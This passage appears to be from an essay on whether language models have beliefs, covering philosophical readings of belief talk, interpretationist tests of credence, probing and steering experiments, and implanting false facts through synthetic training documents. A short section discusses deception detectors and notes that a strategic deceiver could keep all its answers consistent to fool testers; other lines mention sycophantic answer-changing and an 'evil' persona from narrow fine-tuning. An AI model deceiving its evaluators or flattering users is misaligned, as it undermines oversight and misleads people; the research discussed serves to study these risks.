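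They also note that we can say "Simon answered our question, and so did Claude." If "answered" were loose only for Claude, it is hard to see how "so did" could cover both. But loose speech allows this, since we can say "The bus leaves at three, and so does the train" even if the bus leaves at exactly three and the train two minutes later.

Their best argument is that answering, unlike time, has no scale. We know what it means to be two minutes away from three o'clock, but not what it means to be slightly short of answering a question. If models can't perform intentional acts at all, then a person who replies to a question with "Why do you want to know?" may be doing something more like answering than anything a model does, yet we wouldn't call that reply an answer, even loosely.

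This argument is weaker against loose talk of belief, because we could measure how close a model is to believing something by how many of a believer's dispositions it has. We would still have to decide how much each disposition counts, and people who disagree about the conditions for belief would disagree about that too.

We use "sort of" both when speaking loosely, as in "it is sort of three o'clock", and when describing vague cases, as in "he is sort of bald". So Dennett's claim that a machine "sorta" believes something could mean that it is close to being a believer or that it is a borderline case of one.

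### True in a revised sense

Words often gain new literal senses. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly, but not that submarines swim. Shevlin, discussing a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, points out that this difference is irrelevant to fluid mechanics.

Schwitzgebel proposes the term "belief*" for a state that is like belief but need not involve any experiences. Ana's chatbot believes* that you can freeze milk if, roughly speaking:

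- it consistently outputs this when someone asks
- it often does so when the point is relevant to something else, such as planning the week's shopping
- it rarely outputs denials or professions of ignorance
- it draws the obvious conclusions
- it continues to do all this unless it receives evidence to the contrary

In March 2025, Schwitzgebel thought that language models didn't generally meet these conditions, but did well enough on widely known facts, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

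Schwitzgebel also imagines a robot that helps a nurse by fetching pills from a drawer. If someone moves the pills while the robot is away, it will go to the drawer and then start searching or call for help. We would naturally say that the robot believed the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel thinks that, in our current language, such a robot is at best an in-between believer, though it is a perfect example of a believer*. But people will leave out the asterisk when they speak, and in time "believes" may come to mean what "believes*" means now.

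Schwitzgebel thinks the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko should welcome this change. According to Schwitzgebel, Posłajko holds that our ordinary concept treats beliefs as stored states that cause our behaviour. If there are no such states, we need to revise the concept, but we can keep making true and useful belief attributions. Posłajko calls this antirealism about belief, because he denies that any deeper fact settles what belief really is. On such a view, we could extend the word "belief" to robots if that is useful. But Posłajko mentions artificial systems only in passing, so it isn't clear that he would agree.

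In *The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor describes the view that such words are literal but have a different sense as the strongest rival to her own. *What do plants and bacteria want?* (2020) defends a similar view, that most psychological talk about plants and neurons only extends the words' existing senses. Figdor challenges her opponents to give a principled distinction between the two senses that doesn't assume humans are special. Schwitzgebel can answer that belief involves experience and belief* need not. This won't satisfy people who think experience is not essential to belief, since on their view anything that has belief* may also have belief.

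David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief" lets us set this dispute aside. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that the models we interact with are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes that p if we can appropriately interpret it, based on its behaviour, as believing that p. Interpretationists use this condition to explain what belief is, but Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief".

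Ana quasi-believes that there is milk in the fridge, and she also believes it, so "quasi" here doesn't mean "half" or "fake". The fact that a model has quasi-beliefs therefore doesn't show that it has no real beliefs.

Some AI researchers use a similar definition without coining a new word. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the degree to which a system has a belief depend on how well we can predict its behavior by treating it as an agent with that belief. On this definition, belief comes in degrees, but belief attributions are still entirely literal.

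Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires may be too easy to have. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, says that we could credit ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966, with a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Yet ELIZA seems to differ from a modern language model in more than degree. Chalmers could reply that a few simple rules describe ELIZA's behavior better than any desire does, so it isn't appropriate to interpret ELIZA as an agent.

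Congdon also thinks that we will eventually have to decide whether a model's quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Whether we have to depends on what we want to know. To predict what the chatbot will suggest for the leftover milk, Ana only needs to know what it quasi-believes. But she can't infer from this that it would *feel* surprised to learn that milk doesn't freeze.

### Fiction and role play

*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) describes John playing make-believe with a child, Anne, and a robot, NAO. When John says "NAO believes that this is an apple", he means only that NAO believes this in their story. His statement can be true even if the robot believes nothing, just as it is true in the stories that Holmes lives in Baker Street.

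In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) defends a similar view, that chatbot outputs have meaning only within a kind of make-believe. Cappelen and Dever explain the idea with a children's tea party that uses leaves as cups. If the wind blows a leaf away, a guest in the game has lost a cup, though no child decided this. Similarly, when the chatbot outputs "Yes", in the game it has told Ana she can freeze milk, whether or not she expected it to.

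Cappelen and Dever reply that people who talk to chatbots lack the freedom of children at play. If a stick breaks during a game of knights, the children can decide whether the sword has broken too, but Ana can't decide that "Yes" means something else. This shows that talking to a chatbot is unlike that sort of game, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of pretense, since readers of a novel can't decide what the characters say either. A more serious problem for the pretense view is that people generally know when they are pretending, and many people who say that a chatbot answered their question don't think they are.

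Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, recommend describing a chatbot as playing a role. We can then use ordinary psychological words for what it does, including its apparent deception and self-awareness, without attributing human characteristics that it lacks. This works well for some strange outputs, such as one that Shevlin mentions, in which a version of Anthropic's Claude that ran a vending machine business announced that it would make deliveries in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It is easier to see this announcement as part of a role than as a belief about what it would wear.

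Shevlin doubts that role play can be the whole explanation, because role play seems to need a player. When an actor improvises an angry character, we understand the character's outburst because the actor really intends to seem angry. Authors likewise have real beliefs about how their characters would behave. If a model has no mental states at all, it is unclear why we can predict it so well by treating it as a character. Shevlin notes that Shanahan and colleagues recognise this problem and avoid strong claims about whether models really have mental states.

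One answer is that models learn to imitate patterns in human writing. Shevlin compares this to a parlour game in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment, producing a coherent story that nobody planned. The comparison suits early models, which often drifted between voices. Shevlin thinks it is less convincing for current models, which keep a stable character while searching the web, taking in new information and cooperating with other systems.

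This is a good reason to think that something in the model tracks the conversation and guides its output. But it doesn't show that the model believes what its character asserts. An actor can play someone who thinks the Earth is flat without believing it. Even if there is a player with beliefs, Ana's sentence could be true of the character but false of the player.

*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) makes a case that the character may instead have mental states of its own. On this view, the user and the model create the character together, much as players of Dungeons & Dragons do, and its mental states consist of real patterns in their exchange. The character could persist if a different model took over halfway through the conversation. If this is right, a belief attribution that begins in role play can be literally true of the character,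 though not of the model.

### Figurative

If Ana's sentence is figurative, it is like "My lawn is thirsty", Searle's example of as-if intentionality. A speaker can usually explain a figure of speech in plainer words. In Cappelen and Dever's example, someone says that the stock market is depressed and, if asked, explains that prices are down.

If Ana tried to do the same by saying that the chatbot outputs "yes" when someone asks whether you can freeze milk, she would leave out the shopping plans, the advice about leftovers and everything else she expects from it. The more of these she adds, the closer her paraphrase comes to Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief*, and the less it looks like an explanation of a metaphor. The figurative reading is more plausible for a thermostat, whose whole routine can be described in one short sentence.

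### What each view allows

Someone with a graded view can say that Ana's sentence is true or borderline, depending on how well the chatbot meets the conditions for belief and how much the word "believes" requires. They can't call it figurative merely because the chatbot is low on the scale. If, like Dennett, they think "belief" describes an ideal that nobody fits perfectly, they can call it an approximation. But then "Ana believes that there is milk in the fridge" is an approximation too, though a much better one. They have little need for a revised sense of "believes", since the ordinary sense already allows for simple believers.

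Someone with a threshold view must first decide whether the chatbot meets the minimum condition. If it clearly does, the sentence can be literal and true, even if the chatbot's beliefs are few or strange. If the condition has a vague edge and the chatbot falls there, the sentence is borderline. If the chatbot clearly fails, the sentence is false in its ordinary sense. It could still be close enough to the truth for Ana's purposes, or it could be true in a revised sense, true within a fiction, or a good figure of speech.

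Suppose the chatbot clearly fails the condition but does well in most other respects. Both theorists could expect it to suggest freezing the leftover milk, and both could agree that Ana meant her sentence literally. But one could say that her sentence is at least partly true, and the other would have to say that it is false.

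## Testing whether one set of beliefs predicts a language model's answers

When Ana expects her chatbot to suggest freezing the leftover milk, she is predicting its behavior from what she takes it to believe. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which word, or part of a word, comes next. Its developers train the model further to act as a helpful assistant. It produces a reply by predicting one piece at a time and adding each piece to the text.

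In *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to language models. On their criterion, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions sufficiently well by assuming that it has them and is rational. This closely resembles the test in Dennett's *True Believers*, and neither test has an exact cut-off.

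Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that the beliefs and desires must also form a coherent and fairly simple set. This is because any behaviour makes sense if we attribute strange enough beliefs, as Wilder explains in *do llms have beliefs*. If the chatbot said on Monday that you can freeze milk and denied it on Tuesday, we could suppose it believes that milk freezes only on Mondays, but we would have little reason to trust our prediction for Wednesday.

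### Sixteen questions about each case

Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this idea into a numerical test in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. One domain was Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify the hidden werewolves.

| Domain | What the model read | The unknown | The basic decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | A patient's age, habits and medical history | Whether the patient has chronic kidney disease | Whether to screen the patient |
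| Werewolf | A game transcript, as one player saw it | Whether another player is a werewolf | Whether to vote that player out |
| Social science | A description of two versions of a survey experiment | Whether the average result is higher in version A | Which version to follow up |

The researchers asked 16 questions about every case. In three, they asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, they asked for the basic decision. In the other 12, they told the model when to act, using four cut-offs, each expressed in three ways.

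For the 20% cut-off, one prompt contained an instruction to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another described a bet that won 4 points if the patient had the disease and lost 1 point otherwise. If the probability is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above 0.2. A third prompt set the penalty for missing a sick patient at four times the penalty for screening a healthy one, which gives the same cut-off.

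If a model has a single degree of belief about each patient, its 16 answers should be consistent with one another. For example, a model that puts the probability at 25% should screen the patient when the cut-off is 20% but not when it is 33.3%, and it should accept the bet that wins 4 points but refuse one that wins 2.

### Predicting a decision from a hidden number

Smolin and Wilder suppose that behind a model's answers about each case there is a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which stands for its degree of belief, or credence. We can't observe z directly, but we can estimate it from some of the answers and use it to predict the others. For a yes-or-no decision, the equation is

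logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β·logit(z)

Here a = 1 means "yes", and logit(p) is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 1/2. The number β measures how strongly the decision depends on z. "Yes" and "no" are equally likely when logit(z) = −α/β. The researchers estimated α and β for each question from about two-thirds of the cases and tested their predictions on cases they had set aside.

Suppose, with invented figures, that α = 3 and β = 2 for the basic screening decision. The tipping point is then at logit(z) = −1.5, or z ≈ 0.18. If a model's answers to the probability questions suggest that z is 0.30 for a new patient, we can predict its decision as follows:

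1. logit(0.30) = ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ −0.85.
2. α + β·logit(z) = 3 + 2 × (−0.85) = 1.30.
3. Pr(a = 1) = 1/(1 + e^−1.30) ≈ 0.79.

So the model has a 79% chance of recommending screening. If z were 0.05, the chance would be about 5%. With a β of 10 and the same tipping point, the chance at z = 0.30 would be over 99%, so the model would behave almost as if it had a firm cut-off. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models came closer to this pattern.

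We can also use a model's decisions to predict the probability it will state. If it screens a patient at the 20% cut-off but not at 33.3%, z is probably between those values.

The test is informative only if the equation is simple. If any relation between z and the answers were allowed, a single number could encode any behaviour, since its digits could list the 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore require a higher z to make "yes" more likely on every question. They also tried a second hidden number and more flexible curves, but neither detectably improved the predictions.

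### How well the predictions did

The researchers predicted all the decisions from the three probability answers, then the probability answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions in two ways. *Concordance* is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order. For example, if a model screened one patient and not another, the predicted chance of screening should be higher for the first. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. R² is the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions account for.

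The capable models had a concordance of about 0.8 to 0.95 and an R² of about 60% to 90%. Weaker models did much worse, and scores broadly rose with general ability. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and stronger ones now exist.

Because α and β can differ between questions, a model can score well even if it treats equivalent questions differently. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the same decision when it was worded differently. Such a model might give an event a 60% probability and still refuse a favourable bet on it. Smolin and Wilder suggest that it could have a degree of belief that guides all its answers without holding that belief as a probability.

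They also ran a harder test, with a single α and β for all three ways of expressing the cut-off. They estimated these from two of the ways and predicted answers to the third, then did the same with domains. R² for the most capable models was still about 60% to 80%, but predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

For the best models, asking once for the probability as a number recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. The researchers measured performance as concordance above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. For example, if all the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%.

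However, a system can fit the equation well without being a plausible believer. A short program could calculate a risk score from a patient's age and medical history and compare it with the cut-off in the prompt. It would fit better than any of the nine models, but few people would say it had beliefs about the patient. An interpretationist can reply that the program handles only one kind of question, whereas a single language model does well in three unrelated domains and can also discuss the patient. This reply seems right, but it depends on how much else we can predict about the model, which the scores don't measure.

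### Betting against their own probabilities

Language models have looked much less coherent in other tests. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models how likely various future events were, then showed them a market's probabilities and asked them to bet. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market's probability is 40%. No model bet in line with its own estimates more than 79% of the time, and some strong models bet against theirs more often than not.

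Even if seeing the market's figure changed the models' estimates, that would explain smaller bets but not bets on the wrong side. Someone who starts at 70% and moves toward the market's 40% is still above 40% unless they adopt the market's figure completely, in which case they have no reason to bet either way.

Pal and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models treat bets differently from stronger ones. The two studies also differ in what they count as a model's belief. Pal and colleagues compare the bets with an estimate they elicited separately, while Smolin and Wilder treat every answer, including a stated probability, as imperfect evidence of z.

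Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested whether a model's stated probability includes all the information that guides its decisions. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of having a disease, but diagnoses it in only some of them. If the 30% includes all the information behind the diagnoses, the disease should be equally common among the patients the model diagnosed and those it didn't. In all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset, the decision provided information about who was ill beyond what the stated probability provided.

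For the strongest models, the decisions added little information beyond the stated probabilities. Adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, compared with 15% for Llama-4 Scout. So the stated probabilities were useful but imperfect summaries.

Models also update their probabilities poorly. Suppose a model assigns a patient a 0.2 probability of diabetes, and we then give it a test result that it rates as three times as likely in people with diabetes as in people without it. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability should be (3 × 0.2)/(3 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.43. Pal and colleagues found that models' updated probabilities differed greatly from the values calculated this way. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the original.

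But departing from Bayes' theorem can improve a model's performance. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for models to take in evidence. Some gave nearly Bayesian results. With others, the models seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic beliefs about the world are inaccurate. If so, calculating correctly from those beliefs needn't help.

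These failures show that the models aren't ideally rational, but people aren't either. They also break the rules of probability and let the wording of a question affect their answers. An interpretationist only needs a system to be rational enough for belief attributions to be useful in predicting what it does. The failures in betting are more serious than the failures in updating, because a belief does little to help us predict a system's actions if we can't even use it to predict which side the system will bet on.

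### Whether the model or the conversation believes

A popular model takes part in a huge number of conversations at once. Suppose it tells Ana that a Werewolf player is probably guilty and tells her flatmate that the same player is probably innocent. We could say that one believer has contradicted itself, or that two believers disagree. Beckmann and Butlin discuss several candidates for the believer:

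- The *model* is the program with its learned settings, wherever it runs.
- A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running the model.
- A *virtual instance* is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware.
- A *thread* is a whole conversation, even if the provider switches to another model partway through.

Physical instances are poor candidates, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve several conversations. Beckmann and Butlin say that Goldstein and Lederman also reject the model, arguing that no attribution of beliefs and desires adequately predicts its behaviour. Chalmers rejects it too and favours threads.

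Some evidence supports testing for one set of beliefs within a single conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities models give in different conversations often break the rules of probability, while stronger models mostly obey them within one conversation. However, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) found that leading models rarely contradict themselves when asked the same clear question repeatedly, although models with narrow extra training often do.

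Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's reported probability depends on the earlier conversation. They had two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half the variance among the probabilities reported for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

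For example, if a model's reports on one patient have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, two reports that follow the same reasoning would typically differ by about 10 points, and two that follow different reasoning by about 14. The researchers could predict some of a model's answers from answers it gave after different reasoning about the same case, but they usually did better with answers that followed the same reasoning. It therefore makes sense to attribute some beliefs to the model and others to a particular conversation. Similarly, two people with the same education may disagree about a patient after thinking the case over separately.

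The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything in a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer. A language model runs once for each new piece of text, and Birch argues that little connects one run to the next except the transcript and the model's unchanged settings. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each run also draws on stored results from earlier runs. By the 101st piece of text, Llama 3 70B has 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. They think these links favour the virtual instance. Birch could answer that anyone with the model could recalculate the stored results from the transcript, so they add nothing to the two connections he already allows. Beckmann and Butlin could say that what matters is how earlier processing actually affects later processing, even if someone could reproduce the stored results.

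The believer could also be a *persona*, a character that a model adopts. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can push it into an "evil" persona that also appears in unrelated conversations. If a prompt turns a helpful assistant into a villain, someone who takes the virtual instance as the believer could say that the instance has changed its beliefs, while someone who takes the persona as the believer would say that a different believer has replaced the first.

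### Lies, mistakes and role play

Suppose the chatbot tells Ana that you can't freeze milk. The statement is a mistake if the chatbot believes it and a lie if the chatbot believes the opposite. If the chatbot has no beliefs about milk, the statement is neither. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. To train a deception detector, researchers need examples of deception and honesty, and they can't label the examples without making claims about the model's beliefs and goals.

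This kind of deception takes more than false signals. A dog may whine at the door as though it needs the toilet and then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or may only have learned that whining gets it outside. One test is whether it gives up when the owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may not be trying to influence what Alice believes.

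Prompts make labelling harder still, because a prompt can get a model to lie, give it a role to play or change what it believes. We could use an approach like Smolin and Wilder's to investigate which of these has happened. If a prompt makes a model tell patients they are healthy but leaves its screening decisions and bets unchanged, the model probably doesn't believe what it is telling them. If all the answers change together, either the model's beliefs have changed or it is playing a role consistently, and we may not be able to find out which by asking more questions under the same prompt.

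A skilled deceiver could also keep all its answers consistent with a false report. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that passing their tests wouldn't rule this out. Smolin and Wilder think their results support benchmarks that define lies relative to a model's elicited beliefs. That is reasonable if the model has no motive to mislead its testers, but a strategic deceiver would have one.

### What the scores measure

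Concordance and R² measure how well the model's answers fit the hypothesis that a single credence guides them. This fit comes in degrees, but a concordance of 0.9 doesn't make the model nine-tenths of a believer. Nor does a z of 0.1 make it a tenth of one, since z is a credence.

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs if a set of beliefs fits enough of its behaviour well enough. To conclude that a better fit makes the system *more* of a believer, we would also need Dennett's claim that believing is approximating an ideal. Goldstein and Lederman's criterion doesn't require that claim.

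If interpretationism is false, a good fit is at most evidence of belief. Someone with a threshold view can accept every score and still ask whether the model has the right kind of internal states. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and deny that the models believe anything. Conversely, according to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a language model's internal states could have content even if its behaviour were too disorganised for it to have beliefs.

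The results matter even to people who are unsure about interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs when they find behaviour that beliefs explain well. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in interpretationism and is sure that models have no beliefs if it is false. If they became convinced from the scores that GPT-5.6 Terra meets the interpretationist standard, and their view of interpretationism stayed the same, their credence that the model has beliefs would be 0.4. They could still think that the model either has beliefs in the fullest sense or has none at all.

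## Language models measured against the proposed thresholds

Researchers can record every number that a language model computes, and can change any of them to see what happens. This lets them look directly for the internal states that threshold views require, whereas nobody can look inside Ana's brain and pick out her belief about the milk.

When a language model processes a sentence, it converts each word into a long list of numbers and updates the list in several dozen steps, called layers. We can think of each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A *probe* is a separate, usually simple program that learns to predict something from these points, such as whether the sentence is true. If true sentences tend to lie further along some direction than false ones, researchers call that direction a truth direction.

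### Four standards for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards that such a representation must meet to count as belief-like:

- *Accuracy*: it marks mostly true sentences as true, on subjects where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it gives the same verdict on "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation.
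- *Uniformity*: we can read it in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or anything else.
- *Use*: the model relies on it, as it would on a belief, in working out what to write.

A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the more fully a representation meets the standards, the more helpful it is to think of that representation as belief-like.

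High accuracy is not enough to show that a probe detects truth, because many other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences. An earlier probe identified true statements of common facts with over 80% accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the property it detected coincided with truth only in sentences without "not".

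Even a probe that is always right may detect information the model never uses. We might tell from the crumbs on Ana's shirt that she had toast for breakfast, but the crumbs play no part in her decisions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein describe how this could happen with a model trained on the moves of a board game. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the model's states, apply the rules and compute where every piece is, even if the model had no record of the board.

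We can test whether an internal state guides a model's advice by changing that state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who is going out in the rain and could also take a newspaper or an apple. We then push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, we have evidence that the state was guiding its advice as a belief would.

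### Changing the state and checking the answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found models that had the right information but didn't use it. The test sentences were negated statements about geography, like "Paris is not in Italy". Probes perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones in two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, both base models that had not yet been trained as assistants.

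The models' own answers were much worse. Converted to concordance, where guessing gives 0.5, Laubrock's scores are about 0.71 for OLMo 2 and about 0.27 for Apertus. Apertus therefore tended to rate the false statements as more likely to be true than the true ones. A probe trained on statements without negation made the same kind of mistake, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together.

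After fine-tuning on example conversations, the two models scored about 0.99 and 1. Laubrock then copied internal states from the fine-tuned models into the base models as they processed the same statements. Copying only the layer-16 states at the words after the statement raised OLMo 2's score from about 0.67 to 0.99 on a smaller set of statements and Apertus's from 0.27 to 1.

This replaces everything the model has computed at those positions, so it doesn't isolate truth. Laubrock also moved the states along the truth direction alone, a technique called steering. In the fine-tuned models, this shifted the answers as expected, and by more than steering along the control directions did. In the base models, it had no clear effect. So on these statements, the base models met the accuracy standard but not the use standard.

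Other experiments have found smaller effects. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a direction in the model Qwen2-7B, learned from 200 questions, that separates correct from incorrect answers. On 617 other questions, steering from one end of this direction to the other changed the model's score by 9.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for a random direction. The random direction serves as a control because a push in any direction may disturb a model. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds another control by checking whether steering changes the probability of correct words more than that of random words.

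Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that uniformity and use can conflict. They tested probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and fiction. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others, but did little better than chance at detecting when a model had changed its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all of these cases together worked on all of them, so there was at least one general truth direction.

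But on 1,024 factual questions, steering a model along the general direction made the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to a wrong one, whereas steering along directions specific to one subject made it about 5% more likely on average. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of the specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes. The general direction may also have done badly because it included information about flattery, which was irrelevant to the questions.

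The effect of a direction may vary even within one topic. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports steering a model along a direction that made it answer "yes" in simple settings. On questions about chakras, steering in the middle of a long conversation had the opposite effect from steering with no prior conversation.

These problems are serious for building a lie detector, but less serious for the claim that models have beliefs. Nobody thinks that Ana must store her beliefs about milk and President McKinley in the same format. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, which ensures that *we* can find and read the representation. Failing the standard of use matters more, since no account of belief counts a state that guides nothing as a belief.

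### Constancy without a stimulus

Burge's threshold is hard to apply to a model that has only processed text. Objects such as milk and fridges don't stimulate it, so it has no varying stimulation from which to recover their size or colour. But the wording of its input does vary, and a model that treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike is stable across that variation. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence requires this stability.

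Thousands of writers have described Paris in different ways, and their sentences are very indirect effects of the city. Goldstein and Levinstein report that Gurnee and Tegmark found a fairly accurate map of the world's places in the internal states of Llama-2, and that the map held up when the prompt changed. The model seems to have separated where Paris is from how people write about it. Someone could argue that this is a constancy, but Burge's constancies belong to perception, and Ana doesn't perceive Paris when she learns its location from an atlas.

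The best-known result on colour has the same limitation. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a text-only model, the names of some reds with their numerical colour codes. GPT-3 could then match the names of blues to their codes, so it had information about how colours relate to one another. But nothing in the experiment corresponds to the changes in light that colour constancy compensates for.

Models that process images face Burge's problem of working out an object's size from the visual angle it takes up. Correct estimates of people's heights in photographs would be weak evidence of size constancy, because a model could base them on typical adult height. A better test would be to show the model unfamiliar objects at many distances and look for an internal state that tracks their real size.

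Researchers could then alter the state that represents distance. If halving the represented distance also halved the size given in the model's output, the model would be combining angle and distance as our visual system does. A critic could still ask, as we did about the thermostat that corrects for sunlight, whether calling the state accurate explains anything that the calculation doesn't.

### Tracking a situation

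The classic evidence that a language model can track a situation comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a small model on lists of moves, without describing the rules or the board. Probes of its internal states classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the state for a square, the model's predictions changed to match the edited board. This showed that the model used the information, but only to predict moves.

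*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers, the kind of network behind language models, as they learn to predict sequences involving several interacting agents. As their predictions improved, the networks developed a separate representation of each agent's belief state. The researchers replaced one of these representations with one from another sequence and compared the network's predictions with those that Bayes' theorem gives for the new combination. They concluded that the network had learned how predictions depend on beliefs and had not just memorised sequences.

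This is harder to show for a general-purpose model. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b move through a grid where it had to collect a key and pass a locked door. Before the model began its written reasoning, probes on its internal states showed whether it had the key and whether the door was open, with 100% accuracy in situations not used to train them. The probes also located the model within one cell of its true position 95.5% of the time.

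However, the model didn't always act on such information. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, it correctly reported a wall in one direction and then tried to move that way. They also tried to control its moves by steering its states during the reasoning. This produced the intended move 3.6% of the time, the same rate as steering in a random direction. They were steering toward an action rather than editing the model's map of the grid, and they note that edits elsewhere in the network might work better.

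Editing the written reasoning worked far better. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, it switched to that move in every case where it had been less than 70% sure of its first choice, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% sure. A neutral sentence changed its preference only 9.6% of the time. So the model is guided partly by text it has already written, which is outside its internal states. Ana also relies on written text when she follows a shopping list, but she can usually remember some of the items without it.

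The model also had access to the whole grid at every step, so we can learn little about detachment from this experiment. A test of detachment would need to check whether a model can use information that isn't in the prompt.

### Drawing consequences from an implanted fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in the model Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, in which it was true, and trained the model on them together with ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 facts, one at a time, and then tested the model in three ways:

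1. They gave it a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven.
2. They asked about an effect of the fact without mentioning the fact itself, for example about safety rules in commercial bakeries.
3. They asked for a rough estimate that depended on it, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment.

The trained models generally gave answers that fitted the false fact, except when that fact was absurd. This is good evidence of detachment, because nothing in the prompt mentioned 450°F and the same information guided several different tasks. It is less clear evidence of inference, because the documents described a world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications. The models may therefore have learned some consequences directly instead of working them out.

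The researchers also tried editing specific associations inside the network, which often implanted one consequence of a fact without the others. Models edited this way resembled Mrs T, who could still say that McKinley was assassinated but not whether he was dead. The models trained on documents were much less like her, which suggests that a model's information needs to be connected in many ways before it plays anything like the role of a belief.

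The implanted facts also survived most challenges. Slocum and colleagues told the models they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, but this made little difference. When another model argued against them over four turns, they often argued back and cited supporting details. Brandom requires believers to give reasons like this, though he would also ask whether the model treats its earlier claims as commitments. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Like Juliet, it seemed to have some dispositions of a believer and some of a disbeliever.

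Recombination has improved since the earlier models, which had the "reversal curse" and could handle "A is B" but fail with "B is A". A gap like this is a reason to doubt that a model's states have reusable parts. Laubrock's experiment tests another simple combination, a known fact with "not". Four of the six base models answered poorly, but all six post-trained models did well. Combining facts with "not" is only a small part of what Evans's constraint requires. Probes had also found the combined information even in the models that failed, so the difference was in the models' answers.

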